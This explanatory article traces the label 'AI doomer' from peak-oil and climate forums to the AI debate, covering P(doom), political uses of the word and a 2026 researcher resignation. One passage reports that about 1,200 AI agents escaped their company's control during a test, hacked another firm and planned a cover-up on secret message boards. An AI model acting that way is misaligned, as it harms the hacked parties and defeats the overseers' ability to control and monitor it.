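# What "AI doomer" means, and where a development ban ends and a testing or explicability requirement begins

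## Where the word "doomer" came from

"AI doomer" is a label for someone alarmed about artificial intelligence (AI), especially someone who fears that it could cause human extinction. According to *What is an "AI doomer"?*, an entry in an online guide to AI risk, people who dismiss such fears often use the label as a put-down. People also use it more broadly for those who want AI development stopped, and sometimes for anyone who wants the industry regulated. The term has entered national politics in the United States. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that David Sacks, the former White House AI and crypto czar, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' low opinion of AI.

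Before "doomer" was applied to AI, it meant someone who expected civilization to collapse from a shortage of oil, and later someone who expected climate change to cause the collapse. The word's strongest association, which dates from those years, is fatalism, the belief that the end will come whatever anyone does.

### Peak oil

The noun is centuries old. Merriam-Webster gives two early senses of *doomer*: a person who pronounces a legal sentence, such as a judge, and a person who foretells misfortune, as by reading omens. Robert Greene used the second sense in a late sixteenth-century play when he called the goddess Ate a "doomer of bad-boding fates". Few people used the word before 2005, according to the etymologist Barry Popik, who collects dated examples of words and phrases. It caught on that year among people worried about peak oil.

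Peak oil is the point at which the world extracts crude oil at its highest rate, after which production falls for good. Yale-NUS College's *Peak Oil* recounts that a subculture convinced the peak was close formed in the mid-2000s, when oil prices were rising. Much of it lived on web forums. Popik's earliest example from one of them is a post of February 23, 2005, whose writer asked other members to name the most influential posters and, "just for a bit of fun", to grade each one's view of the outcome. An optimist expected no effects, a moderate expected serious effects that people would survive, and a doomer thought "its all over for the human race". Newspapers noticed the forums and their doomers in 2008.

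In that first post, the word described only a forecast. Within five weeks, another forum member was using it for the attitude that all effort is futile. This member rejected a fellow poster's claim to be a doomer, arguing that someone who had written a book and hundreds of posts was a fighter, and that nobody who thought effort futile would take such trouble. Ever since, the word has mixed the idea that things will go very badly with the idea that nothing can be done.

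For peak-oil doomers the second idea followed from the first. A pseudonymous former believer set out the reasoning in Peak Oil Debunked's *307. CONFESSIONS OF AN EX-DOOMER* (2006). The website Life After the Oil Crash had persuaded the writer that once production began to fall, it would be too late to change energy sources, because building the replacements takes energy that would no longer be there. It had also persuaded the writer that the alternatives could not supply enough energy in any case, and that billions of people would starve or die in wars over what remained, because modern farming depends on fossil fuels. If those premises are right, giving up is a reasonable conclusion. The writer came to think they were wrong. For instance, factories already use energy to build millions of inefficient cars and could build efficient ones with the same energy, so the transition need not add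 to present energy use.

The same writer distinguished two kinds of doomer. Fatalists saw no point in preparing. "Powerdowners" said they had a plan to wind industrial society down to an agrarian one, though the plan seemed to involve a great many deaths. The writer found them hard to tell apart because both thought the end of modern life was inevitable. Doomers considered anyone who disagreed an optimist. When the permaculture author Toby Hemenway suggested that peak oil might bring "merely" widespread unemployment and hardship, hundreds of people wrote to call him naive. He recalled this in *The Origins of Peak Oil Doomerism* (Hemenway, 2010), a 2006 essay that he later posted on his own site.

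Hemenway also wrote that many people in the movement "chafe at the label", though he conceded that a lot of them did have an apocalyptic bent. He traced this to an old Western story of destruction followed by rebirth, but added that the doomers might still be right. Such explanations annoyed doomers. In Resilience's *Of doomers, realists, powerdowners and fantasists* (2007), one of them answered a clergyman who had suggested that doomers might secretly want destruction. The writer replied that his views came from the data and that he would rather be called a "realist", and asked what would happen to the argument if he called the other side "fantasists". He was not convinced that civilization was about to end abruptly, but he thought a sensible plan for the future had to allow for it. By 2007, "doomer" already covered people who thought catastrophe was a real possibility as well as those who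 thought it was certain.

Some doomers were certain that industrial society would fail but still worked hard on their own survival. *Meet The Doomers* (Bull, 2009) relays a newspaper's profile of two survivalists preparing for a world something like that of the *Mad Max* films. A former US Army Ranger advised his fellow doomers to adopt a positive attitude.

### Climate despair and the cartoon

In July 2018 Jem Bendell, a professor of sustainable leadership at the University of Cumbria in England, self-published a paper that a journal had turned down. He argued that climate change had made the collapse of society inevitable, probably within about a decade, and that people should adapt their lives to it. Readers downloaded the paper more than half a million times. The BBC's *The 'climate doomers' preparing for society to fall apart* described it as close to a manifesto for self-described climate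 doomers, some of whom were moving north or learning to forage.

The climate scientist Michael Mann objected that the science was wrong, since no credible evidence pointed to inevitable collapse in the near term. He also told the BBC that "doomist" framing leads to the same inaction as denying climate change altogether. Bendell answered that many leaders of the protest movement Extinction Rebellion had read his paper and quit their jobs to campaign full time. Both men offered only impressions of how readers behaved, so the exchange left open whether belief in doom makes people passive. The word "doomer" nevertheless became associated with inaction. When the environmental magazine Grist (2020) included it in its climate words of the year, it defined the outlook as resignation to near-term collapse: "why even bother to try and stop it?" Another Grist article observed that some of these people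 might prefer to call themselves realists, as the peak-oil writer had in 2007.

An internet meme broadened the word to cover general gloom, not just pessimism about a particular problem such as oil or carbon dioxide. In September 2018 users of the anonymous forum 4chan began posting a cartoon "Doomer", a man in his twenties with a dark beanie and a cigarette who had stopped trying. He was one of several caricatures whose names were modelled on "boomer", the slang for a member of the postwar generation. During the Covid-19 lockdowns the same figure illustrated popular playlists of slowed-down, gloomy rock. Merriam-Webster now defines a doomer as someone who is extremely pessimistic, in general or about a particular issue such as AI or the climate, often to the point of thinking that "nothing can be done".

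### The move to AI

People who worried about AI had long talked of "doom" among themselves, but critics did much to popularize "doomer" as a label for them. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* reports that a pseudonymous Twitter user announced "effective accelerationism", a movement for building technology as fast as possible, in May 2022. Its followers dismiss people who dwell on the risks as "doomers" or "decels", short for decelerationists, according to Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*. Skeptics in the press also adopted the word. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* complained that "AI Doomerism" was going mainstream because prestigious newspapers had begun to print the kind of scare story once confined to tabloids.

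On the discussion sites where many people worried about AI gathered, a user named Ruby objected in *some reasons to not say doomer* that outsiders used the label far more often than the people it described, and that it sounded like "boomer", by then a term of mockery. The fatalism it implies fits this group less well than it fitted the oil forums. Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, think extinction is highly probable but still worth trying to prevent. The association with peak oil is also misleading because powerdowners looked forward to the end of industrial society, whereas many people now called doomers are enthusiastic about technology in general and make an exception for advanced AI.

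"P(doom)" has a separate origin. It borrows the notation of probability theory, where P(*x*) is the probability of an event *x*, and means the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. The programmer Tim Tyler was presumably the first to write it, in a comment of May 25, 2009 on LessWrong, a forum for self-described rationalists, who try to reason carefully about uncertain questions and like to put numbers on their beliefs. For years they and some AI researchers used it as shorthand, and partly as a dark joke. It came into wider use after OpenAI released GPT-4, the model behind its most capable chatbot at the time, in March 2023. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers, began to warn the public about AI, and reporters began asking prominent people for their P(doom). By December the expression had appeared in the business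 pages of *The New York Times*.

The "doom" in P(doom) is an event that may or may not happen. Someone who puts the probability at 5 percent thinks humanity will probably survive. In everyday English, though, "doomed" means having no way out, so a listener who hears "doomer" and "P(doom)" in one conversation can easily assume that both imply certainty. The number is also ambiguous because it may refer to the next ten years or the next two hundred, as Isaac King pointed out in *Stop talking about p(doom)*.

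### The Statement on AI Risk

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement signed by several hundred people. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", on a level with pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, had proposed a statement this short. The center said that people still found it hard to speak up about the most extreme risks, and that it hoped to make this easier.

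The signatories included more than 100 professors of AI, among them Hinton and Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who headed the companies building the most advanced systems, also signed. Other signatories included specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear disarmament, philosophers, a member of the US Congress and the musician Grimes. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, wrote that his government was looking at the matter "very carefully".

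People with very different views could sign the statement because it contained no probability and no policy. An open letter two months earlier had called for a pause in AI experiments, while the statement called only for governments and others to take the risk seriously. The executives' signatures made some critics suspect a publicity exercise or an attempt to shape regulation in the companies' favor. Others, including people at Human Rights Watch, thought the talk of extinction distracted from harms that AI was already doing. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, replied that societies can manage several risks at once. Three days after the statement appeared, *The Atlantic* ran an article headlined "AI Doomerism Is a Decoy". The word "doomer", which had described people who had given up, was now also applied to executives who were raising billions of dollars to build the technology they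 warned about.

### Extinction, superintelligence and the frontier

Extinction risk from AI is the chance that AI leads to the death of every human. For example, a virus that terrorists designed with an AI model would cause extinction only if it killed everyone. If it killed nine people in ten, it would be the worst disaster in history, but the survivors could rebuild. Many writers count certain other outcomes as comparable because they are equally permanent, such as AI systems taking control for good while people live on.

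Superintelligence means AI that exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks. A system that outdid the best human experts in chemistry, law, military planning, persuasion and AI design would qualify, but a chess program that beats every grandmaster does not, because it can only play chess. Drafters of laws have defined the term differently, and their wording determines which systems a law would cover.

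A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. GPT-4 was one when it came out, but it no longer is because later models have overtaken it. A frontier model is not necessarily superintelligent or dangerous.

Development is building and training a model, and deployment is putting it to use, whether inside the company or with the public. Suppose a company finishes training a model in March, lets its own engineers write software with it from April, and sells access to customers from July. Development ended in March, and deployment began in April with the engineers' use. A law requiring safety tests before public sale would first affect the company in July, while a law against building such a model would have stopped it before training began.

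## Who is called an AI doomer, and by whom

Few people called AI doomers use the word for themselves. Spencer Kaplan, a Yale anthropologist, has spent time in the San Francisco Bay Area among people who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. In TechTarget's *Beyond AI doomerism*, he says he has never heard any of them call themselves a doomer. Brian Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, told the same publication that the word is "basically a group signifier". It shows that the speaker sides with the effective accelerationists and sees the people they call doomers as opponents.

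Journalists tend to use the word less pointedly, but they disagree about whom it covers. TechTarget reserved "doomerism" for an extreme subset of the people who worry about extinction. In September 2025 an NPR story carried by KPBS (2025) applied "AI Doomers" to people who say it is time to hit the brakes, and pictured Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Four months later Bove (2026), writing in Fortune, described the "AI doomer mindset" as the view that unconstrained AI will eventually be a net negative, a much weaker claim than the one in the book's title. A person could believe the same of cars and want only speed limits and seat belts. If that view is enough to make someone a doomer, the word probably covers many people, since surveys indicate that most Americans support government rules for AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

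### AFP's three camps

In September 2026 the French news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) published a who's who of the AI debate, which the South African broadcaster eNCA ran on its website as *Doomers and boosters* (2026). AFP divided the field into doomers, accelerationists and a cautious middle.

Its doomers are Dario Amodei, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Amodei left OpenAI because he felt it was not taking AI's dangers seriously enough, and co-founded Anthropic, which now competes with OpenAI. Hinton and Bengio are on the list for their public warnings. Tegmark, an MIT physicist, heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute and organized the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. Yudkowsky has been warning of extinction for two decades.

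All five think advanced AI could be catastrophic, but they disagree about what to do. Yudkowsky wants development stopped, and Tegmark's letter asked for a six-month pause. Amodei's company builds and sells frontier models, and a law that stopped development would end much of its business.

The grouping is also hard to apply to anyone new, because AFP used a different test for each camp. It classed people as doomers for warning about AI. It classed others, including the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, as accelerationists for believing in technology's benefits, making their fortunes from it and opposing regulation. It placed companies in the middle based on how they handle politics. Google, Microsoft and Amazon are there because they talk about safety while working in Washington to minimize regulation, and Sam Altman's OpenAI is there because it speaks of AI's dangers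 while still accelerating. Amodei could be described in the same way, and AFP mentioned that critics call him a hypocrite for it, but it left him with the doomers. Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk alongside Amodei, Hinton and Bengio, so a test of stated belief would put all four men together.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is listed with the accelerationists because he has spent years dismissing the danger as overblown, but doubting that AI will kill everyone does not commit anyone to building it faster or leaving it unregulated. Elon Musk does not fit clearly into either camp. AFP mentioned him among the doomers, as an early backer of OpenAI who distrusted Google and a signatory of the pause letter, but he also runs a company that builds frontier models.

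Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) covered the same subject on the same day, with Amodei at one pole and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, at the other. For "doomers", the French headline used *alarmistes* and the Portuguese one used *céticos*, or skeptics. In English, an "AI skeptic" is usually someone who doubts that the technology is as powerful as its makers say, which is nearly the opposite of what Amodei thinks.

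NPR published its own guide that month and said that there are not two sides. Researchers had already made a similar complaint about a different pair of camps. *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) calls the supposed split between "Ethics" and "Alignment" a false binary and describes the groups' real differences and similarities. The Ethics camp is stereotyped as concerned with present harms such as bias, and the Alignment camp as concerned with keeping advanced AI in line with human intentions.

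AFP's scheme leaves out at least one large group. The writer Jasmine Sun, whom the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi interviewed in June 2026, calls its members "AI populists". They see AI as the latest case of corporate elites concentrating power at everyone else's expense, and in the United States they have mostly acted on this by protesting and voting against data centers. They want to restrain the industry but don't necessarily expect extinction. People from different camps also form alliances over particular laws. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen points out that Steve Bannon, a former strategist to President Donald Trump, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, took the same side on an AI bill. Justen works at a center for AI journalism and discloses that its funders include Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy that is a major participant in the dispute.

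### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

That philanthropy, under its earlier name of Open Philanthropy, was Sacks's main target when he attacked the "Doomer Industrial Complex" in November 2025, while he was still at the White House. Roytburg (2025) reported his argument in the Fortune article *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. Sacks wrote on X that rich donors had manufactured public distrust of AI through effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to use data and reason to do the most good they can. As evidence, he cited polling in which 83 percent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States.

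Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who has mapped hundreds of organizations concerned with existential risk from AI. She estimates that a small group of donors has given more than $1 billion to study or reduce that risk. She names Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, whose Open Philanthropy gave by far the most; Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee; Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum; and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the crypto exchange FTX. She thinks the movement is run from the top and has no real grassroots support.

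The donors and their money are real, but the $1 billion covers research as well as publicity, and Open Philanthropy has paid for technical work on alignment at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The polling gap between China and the United States is weak evidence too, because the countries differ in many ways besides the presence of effective altruists. If a campaign about extinction had turned Americans against AI, they would probably be worried about extinction. The Inquirer reported in April 2026 that the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety and want people to worry about extinction, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its possible concerns, after job losses and the effect on human relationships. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, likewise told Fortune that most people's fears are about cheating,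 bias and jobs, and are "not the ones the billionaires talk about".

Sacks has his own interests in AI. While he was in office, The New York Times counted more than 430 investments he held in crypto and AI companies, according to Gizmodo (2025). He later launched an AI super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Other super PACs, backed by Meta, OpenAI and tech figures allied with Trump, call the AI safety community as a whole "doomers" and accuse it of holding back American progress and promoting regulation that would favor Anthropic. Andreessen and his allies fund such committees heavily, according to AFP, and Anthropic is leading an effort to match them.

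AI safety groups also pay for persuasion. The Future of Life Institute planned to spend $100,000 a month on online content about AI. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, sponsored an episode of a popular science show on YouTube that drew 1.8 million views. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley required experienced video makers to devote 60 percent of their output to AI's effects on society, which could include workplace automation as well as catastrophe. The Inquirer article that reports these details discloses that The Washington Post has a content partnership with OpenAI.

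The super PACs accuse the movement of trying to hobble everyone except Anthropic. The suspicion is understandable, because Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticized that company's safety practices, denied that advocates raise the alarm to help the labs. But he thought many of them risked being "too cozy with AI companies" and too slow to propose anything that would hurt those companies much.

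In 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, industry figures including OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". A blog in the alleged attacker's name had discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### After Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had worked at OpenAI before that. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence that could improve itself, and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc,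 2026). Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years at more than 10 percent. Ball recounts in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that Hinton told the BBC this figure was "not unreasonable".

Coxon's thread had drawn 173 million views by late September, and its timing helps to explain the reaction. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) describes a summer of alarming disclosures. In the worst of them, about 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped the company's control during a test. They hacked Hugging Face, another technology company, and used secret message boards they had built to discuss how to cover it up.

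Within days, people were arguing about what sort of person Coxon was. The technology publication The Information called him a "doomsayer" in its headline, *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw*. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, called him a "long-time AGI doomer". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and Ben Goertzel has spent much of his career trying to build it. Goertzel at first believed that Coxon was a programmer who had become frightened in the course of his work. He then concluded that Coxon had belonged to an organized ideological group before joining either company, and had timed his resignation with that group's help. Sacks likewise suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated", according to Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political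 ploy for major players*. In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks said the fear was "becoming a panic".

Calling Coxon a doomer was a way of discounting his testimony, because it implied that he was already worried when he arrived and had only confirmed what he thought, rather than learned something at work. A long-held belief can shape how a person reads new evidence, but many people who fear AI go to work at AI companies because they fear it, and they still see what happens there. Goertzel himself allowed that Coxon's fears seemed "heartfelt", and by the usual account, Coxon left two months before his equity vested. Even if the publicity was well planned, that would not make the warning less accurate.

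*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) is the most detailed look at the reaction. Tyler Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and identify dozens of accounts that were attacking people who warn about AI. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", and criticizing METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. All nine had been around for some time but rose sharply just after Coxon resigned. Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, to Andreessen's firm Andreessen Horowitz, or to political groups close to the industry, such as Leading the Future. Around the same time, Trump posted that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX".

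Johnston asked whether this was honest skepticism or a coordinated campaign. His data show who posted, when, and which accounts had links to the industry. They don't show whether anybody gave instructions, because people who share interests often react to the same news in the same week without being told to. He chose the accounts because they were pushing the attack, so the sample also cannot show how typical they were of everyone who doubted Coxon. Commentators with no known industry ties posted heavily as well, including a few on the left. Johnston openly sympathizes with the people under attack, though he grants that plenty of well-funded groups are trying to spread their own message about AI risk. His best argument is that the campaign tried to make "AI should be regulated" sound like extremism. The word "doomer" suits that purpose because it already covers both people who expect extinction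 and people who want safety rules.

### Critics on the left

Many people who want AI regulated object to the talk of extinction as strongly as Sacks does. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) appeared in The Intercept on September 14, 2026, six days after Coxon's announcement. Altman, Amodei and Musk had just joined calls for a slowdown. Natasha Lennard raised the possibility that this was hype to attract investment, since the people who profit from AI are likely to be the same people who would profit from spending on AI safety. But she argued that, whatever the executives believed, talk of existential risk was a convenient way to avoid the harms AI was already doing, and that it came just as opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines.

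The charges of marketing and distraction are separate and rest on different evidence. AI stocks fell that week, as Lennard acknowledged, so if the warnings were advertising, they did not work well. Jesse McCrosky, a researcher at Mozilla, told TechTarget he thought the fears were mostly genuine but also self-serving, since they lead to the conclusion that philanthropists should pay for the work the worriers already want to do. In *AI Doomer Doublethink*, the skeptical newsletter writer Internet of Bugs divides doomers into true believers and "grifters", but concedes that this is neither charitable nor widely accepted.

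Lennard's own examples cast doubt on the claim that attention to extinction comes at the expense of attention to other harms, because opposition to data centers and classroom AI was growing after years of well-publicized warnings about extinction. Merve Hickok, who leads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit concerned with fairness and accountability, gave the Inquirer a more plausible explanation of how other harms get neglected. The large sums going to the opposing camps have polarized the field, she said, so policymakers see AI safety as something to embrace or push back against. Civil rights then get less attention than they need, even though nobody set out to ignore them.

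Others object to who gets to speak. Rumman Chowdhury, co-founder of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, has observed that the people most worried about extinction tend to be white, male and wealthy, so biased systems seldom hurt them. Ball, writing in the British magazine Prospect, argues that the industry has trained the public to believe that only its own experts understand AI, and that journalists therefore reported Coxon's and Hubinger's claims with hardly any scrutiny. In his view, doomers and boosters are arguing within the industry's own account of AI. The scholars Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres made a related argument when they coined "TESCREAL", an acronym for a bundle of ideologies that includes transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism. They place both doomers and accelerationists in this bundle, as rival believers in an all-powerful AI. Prospect reports that Andreessen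 has cheerfully adopted the term.

Critics of this kind are often grouped under "AI ethics". Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* notes that they favor regulation but tend to think AI's progress has been overstated. They are closer to Bengio than to Andreessen on policy, but closer to LeCun on extinction. Bove's loose definition would make them doomers, although they reject the doomers' central belief. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, has also used their word "distraction", applying it to the idea that AGI is imminent. He was arguing against the fears that lead people to demand regulation, whereas the AI ethics camp wants more regulation, of a different sort.

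The left is divided on these questions. On the day Lennard's article appeared, Futrelle told readers of The Nation, another left-wing magazine, to be afraid and to regulate aggressively. The Hugging Face attack had also made it harder to separate present harms from what McCrosky had called "science fiction scenarios", because agents had hacked a company and planned a cover-up, which is roughly what people in AI safety had been warning about.

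### Names for the other side

Futrelle's title used the closest equivalent insult, "AI risk denier". The term borrows from "climate denier" and suggests that the evidence is settled and that only people who are stubborn or paid to do so still dispute it. The comparison makes the case for AI risk look stronger than it is, because climate scientists can measure warming that has already occurred, while the probability of extinction from AI is a forecast on which eminent researchers disagree. "AI risk skeptic" is a neutral term for the same people.

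Accelerationists use "decel" for anyone who wants AI to go slower, whatever the reason, so a union organizer worried about jobs can be a decel without having any opinion about extinction. They often conflate the word with "doomer", as though anyone who wants delay must be in despair. Andreessen goes further, writing that people who would slow AI down, including those who talk about "tech ethics" or "risk management", are embracing a "nihilistic wish" for fewer people and more suffering.

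Unlike "doomer", "accelerationist" is a label that the people it describes chose. Andreessen calls himself one, and the word describes something they are proud to want. People in AI safety don't want doom, which may be one reason so few of them have adopted "doomer" with similar pride.

### Should anyone use the word?

Ruby, the forum user who complained that outsiders apply "doomer" far more often than the people it describes, had other reasons for avoiding the word, mainly that it turns a belief into an identity. People who conclude from evidence that AI will probably kill everyone can drop that belief if the evidence changes, but once they belong to a group of doomers, they may lose standing among friends by leaving. Ruby had noticed the same pressure around P(doom). When somebody gave an unexpected number, listeners showed surprise, which nudged the speaker to conform, and Ruby admitted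 to having done this. Sorting people into doomers and non-doomers also encourages everyone to talk about each other instead of the arguments, which are harder to dismiss.

The word was also less clear than Ruby had assumed. Ruby had taken it to mean someone with a P(doom) of roughly 80 percent or higher, but a few people at a party defined it differently. Some would include anyone who thought AI was a big problem worth worrying about, even at 5 percent. Others meant a particular circle of researchers around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and gave Hubinger as one example. His September 2026 estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade would make him a doomer by the 5 percent standard, but would not by itself make him one by the 80 percent standard. Those who meant the circle would have counted him even before he published an estimate.

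Ruby preferred full descriptions such as "people who think AI is worth worrying about". The extra words might even help by making it slightly harder to discuss people than ideas. As shorter labels, Ruby suggested "AI pessimist" for someone who thinks a bad outcome is quite likely, and "AI concerned" for someone who thinks it is likely enough to worry about.

Other users disagreed. One thought that social media had made the debate tribal and would keep doing so whatever words people used. Another defended "doomer" as the name for a cluster of beliefs that often go together: that P(doom) is high, that AI will have little effect on the world until it is suddenly very dangerous, and that powerful systems will pursue their goals very consistently. "AI pessimist" captures only the first of these. It also includes people like Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, who are deeply pessimistic about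 AI but scathing about doomers. "Optimist" is also unclear, because it could describe both someone who expects governments to agree on a treaty against superintelligence and someone who thinks AI will replace humanity and looks forward to it.

The bluntest reply was that critics had no polite name to use. This commenter wrote that the movement used to call itself the "AI safety community", until Yudkowsky decided that the phrase had come to mean something tamer and campaigned for "AI notkilleveryoneism", which hardly anyone adopted. The commenter argued that because the movement was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on a political program, others needed a name for it. People now complained that "AI safety" was inaccurate and that "doomer" was rude. The commenter would rather be rude than inaccurate, and would switch as soon as the movement agreed on a name for itself.

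Some people used the word without meaning to be rude. Another participant said that it was common in the offices of AI safety organizations in Berkeley, and at Open Philanthropy, as an ordinary term for a real cluster of views. So some staff at Open Philanthropy, which Sacks placed at the center of the "Doomer Industrial Complex," used "doomer" to describe other people.

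## "Doomer" as a belief about extinction

People who use "doomer" for a belief about extinction differ on how strongly a person has to hold it. The guide *What is an "AI doomer"?* distinguishes three beliefs: that extinction is plausible enough to deserve attention and some sacrifice, that it is highly probable but still worth fighting, and that it is inevitable, so trying to prevent it is a waste of time.

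A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 15 percent is a doomer if the word covers anyone who finds extinction plausible enough to act on, since most people would give up a lot to avoid a 15 percent chance of dying along with everyone they know. But she expects humanity to survive, so the word doesn't fit her if it means someone who thinks extinction is highly probable, let alone inevitable. A journalist could accurately call her a doomer, meaning only that she takes the risk seriously, and leave readers with the impression that she has given up.

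A fatalist thinks nothing anyone does will change the odds of extinction, whatever he believes those odds are. Someone who puts the risk at 60 percent might therefore be a fatalist, while a lobbyist who puts it at 99 percent and works every day to reduce it is not.

There is no natural cutoff at the low end, because the probability that justifies an action depends on how much we would give up by taking it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction could easily justify paying for more safety research, but closing down an industry would be much harder to justify at that probability.

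Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed naming groups by the probability they assign to extinction. People below 2 percent are "AGI risk fractionalists", those from about 2 to 20 percent are "AGI-wary", those from about 20 to 80 percent are "AGI-alarmed", and those above 80 percent are "AGI-grim". Ana would be AGI-wary, which is more informative than "doomer", although it groups her with someone at 3 percent and separates her from someone at 21. Bensinger also suggested separate terms for people's views on whether and when to build AGI, because the probability of extinction does not settle that question. None of these names has caught on.

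### What a P(doom) figure leaves open

The estimates that reached the wider public after Coxon's resignation were "10%, 20%, sometimes far higher", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). They are hard to compare because two people who both say 15 percent may have different outcomes and deadlines in mind and assume different government actions in the meantime.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some people count only literal extinction as doom, while others include the collapse of civilization. The definition can greatly change the estimated probability of doom. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who later became head of research at the US AI Safety Institute, estimated a roughly 50 percent chance that humanity would have "irreversibly messed up our future" within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20 percent chance of an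 AI takeover. The Independent put the larger figure in a headline.

People on both sides of the debate use terms for AI risk loosely. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, note that Bengio has used "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as apparent synonyms, and that the critic Joy Buolamwini moves between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence without clearly separating them. Philosophers often define existential risk broadly enough to include a dystopia that humanity can never escape. Swoboda and colleagues prefer to use the term mainly for extinction, because most of the current discussion is about extinction.

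The blogger Sean Goedecke argued in September 2026 that a little imprecision does no harm, because someone who thought AI might kill 99 percent of people would want the same policies as someone who thought it might kill everyone. That seems right for those two outcomes, but the argument does not extend to broader definitions, which can include wars or accidents that most people would survive.

Estimates also differ in their deadlines. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who saw a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year misaligned AI would prevent people from living normally. Wennerberg compares this with Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent within a decade. Hubinger was talking about AI killing all humans, while Shlegeris was also counting people whom AI had enslaved or whose lives a major war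 had disrupted, so the two men might still agree about extinction.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, say that the term typically refers to extinction within the twenty-first century. A figure given without a time frame could refer to a decade or a century. If the yearly risk were constant, a 10 percent chance of extinction in a decade would become a 65 percent chance in a century, though few people expect it to be constant, since it depends on what people build and when.

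The hardest ambiguity to notice is what the speaker assumes people will do about the danger. Growiec and Prettner distinguish P(doom) from the probability of doom *given* transformative AI, which they define as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people can. Ana might have reached 15 percent by multiplying a 50 percent chance that someone builds such a system by a 30 percent chance that it then kills everyone. Another person might be sure that someone will build it and put the danger at 15 percent. Both report the same P(doom), but Ana thinks the technology is twice as dangerous and sees an even chance that nobody builds it.

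Published figures mix the two kinds. In October 2026 Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI safety institute, gave a P(doom) of 50 percent if someone creates superintelligence. A month earlier the developer of the speech-synthesis site 15.ai had put the chance of extinction by 2100 below 1 percent, on the grounds that "humanity will always find ways to intervene". A ban could be one of those interventions, so a very low P(doom) may rest on the expectation that governments will do roughly what the doomers ask.

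Hinton gave two figures in June 2024. He said his own impression was of a risk above 50 percent, but he lowered his estimate to between 10 and 20 percent after considering everything, including other people's views.

Other estimates cover almost the whole scale. Amodei told Axios in September 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". Kokotajlo said 70 to 80 percent in April 2025. In October 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave a range of 5 to 50 percent, depending on the definition of doom. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence cannot be controlled, has said 99 percent or more, and LeCun's figure is effectively zero. As Axios cautioned, nobody can determine scientifically which estimate is right.

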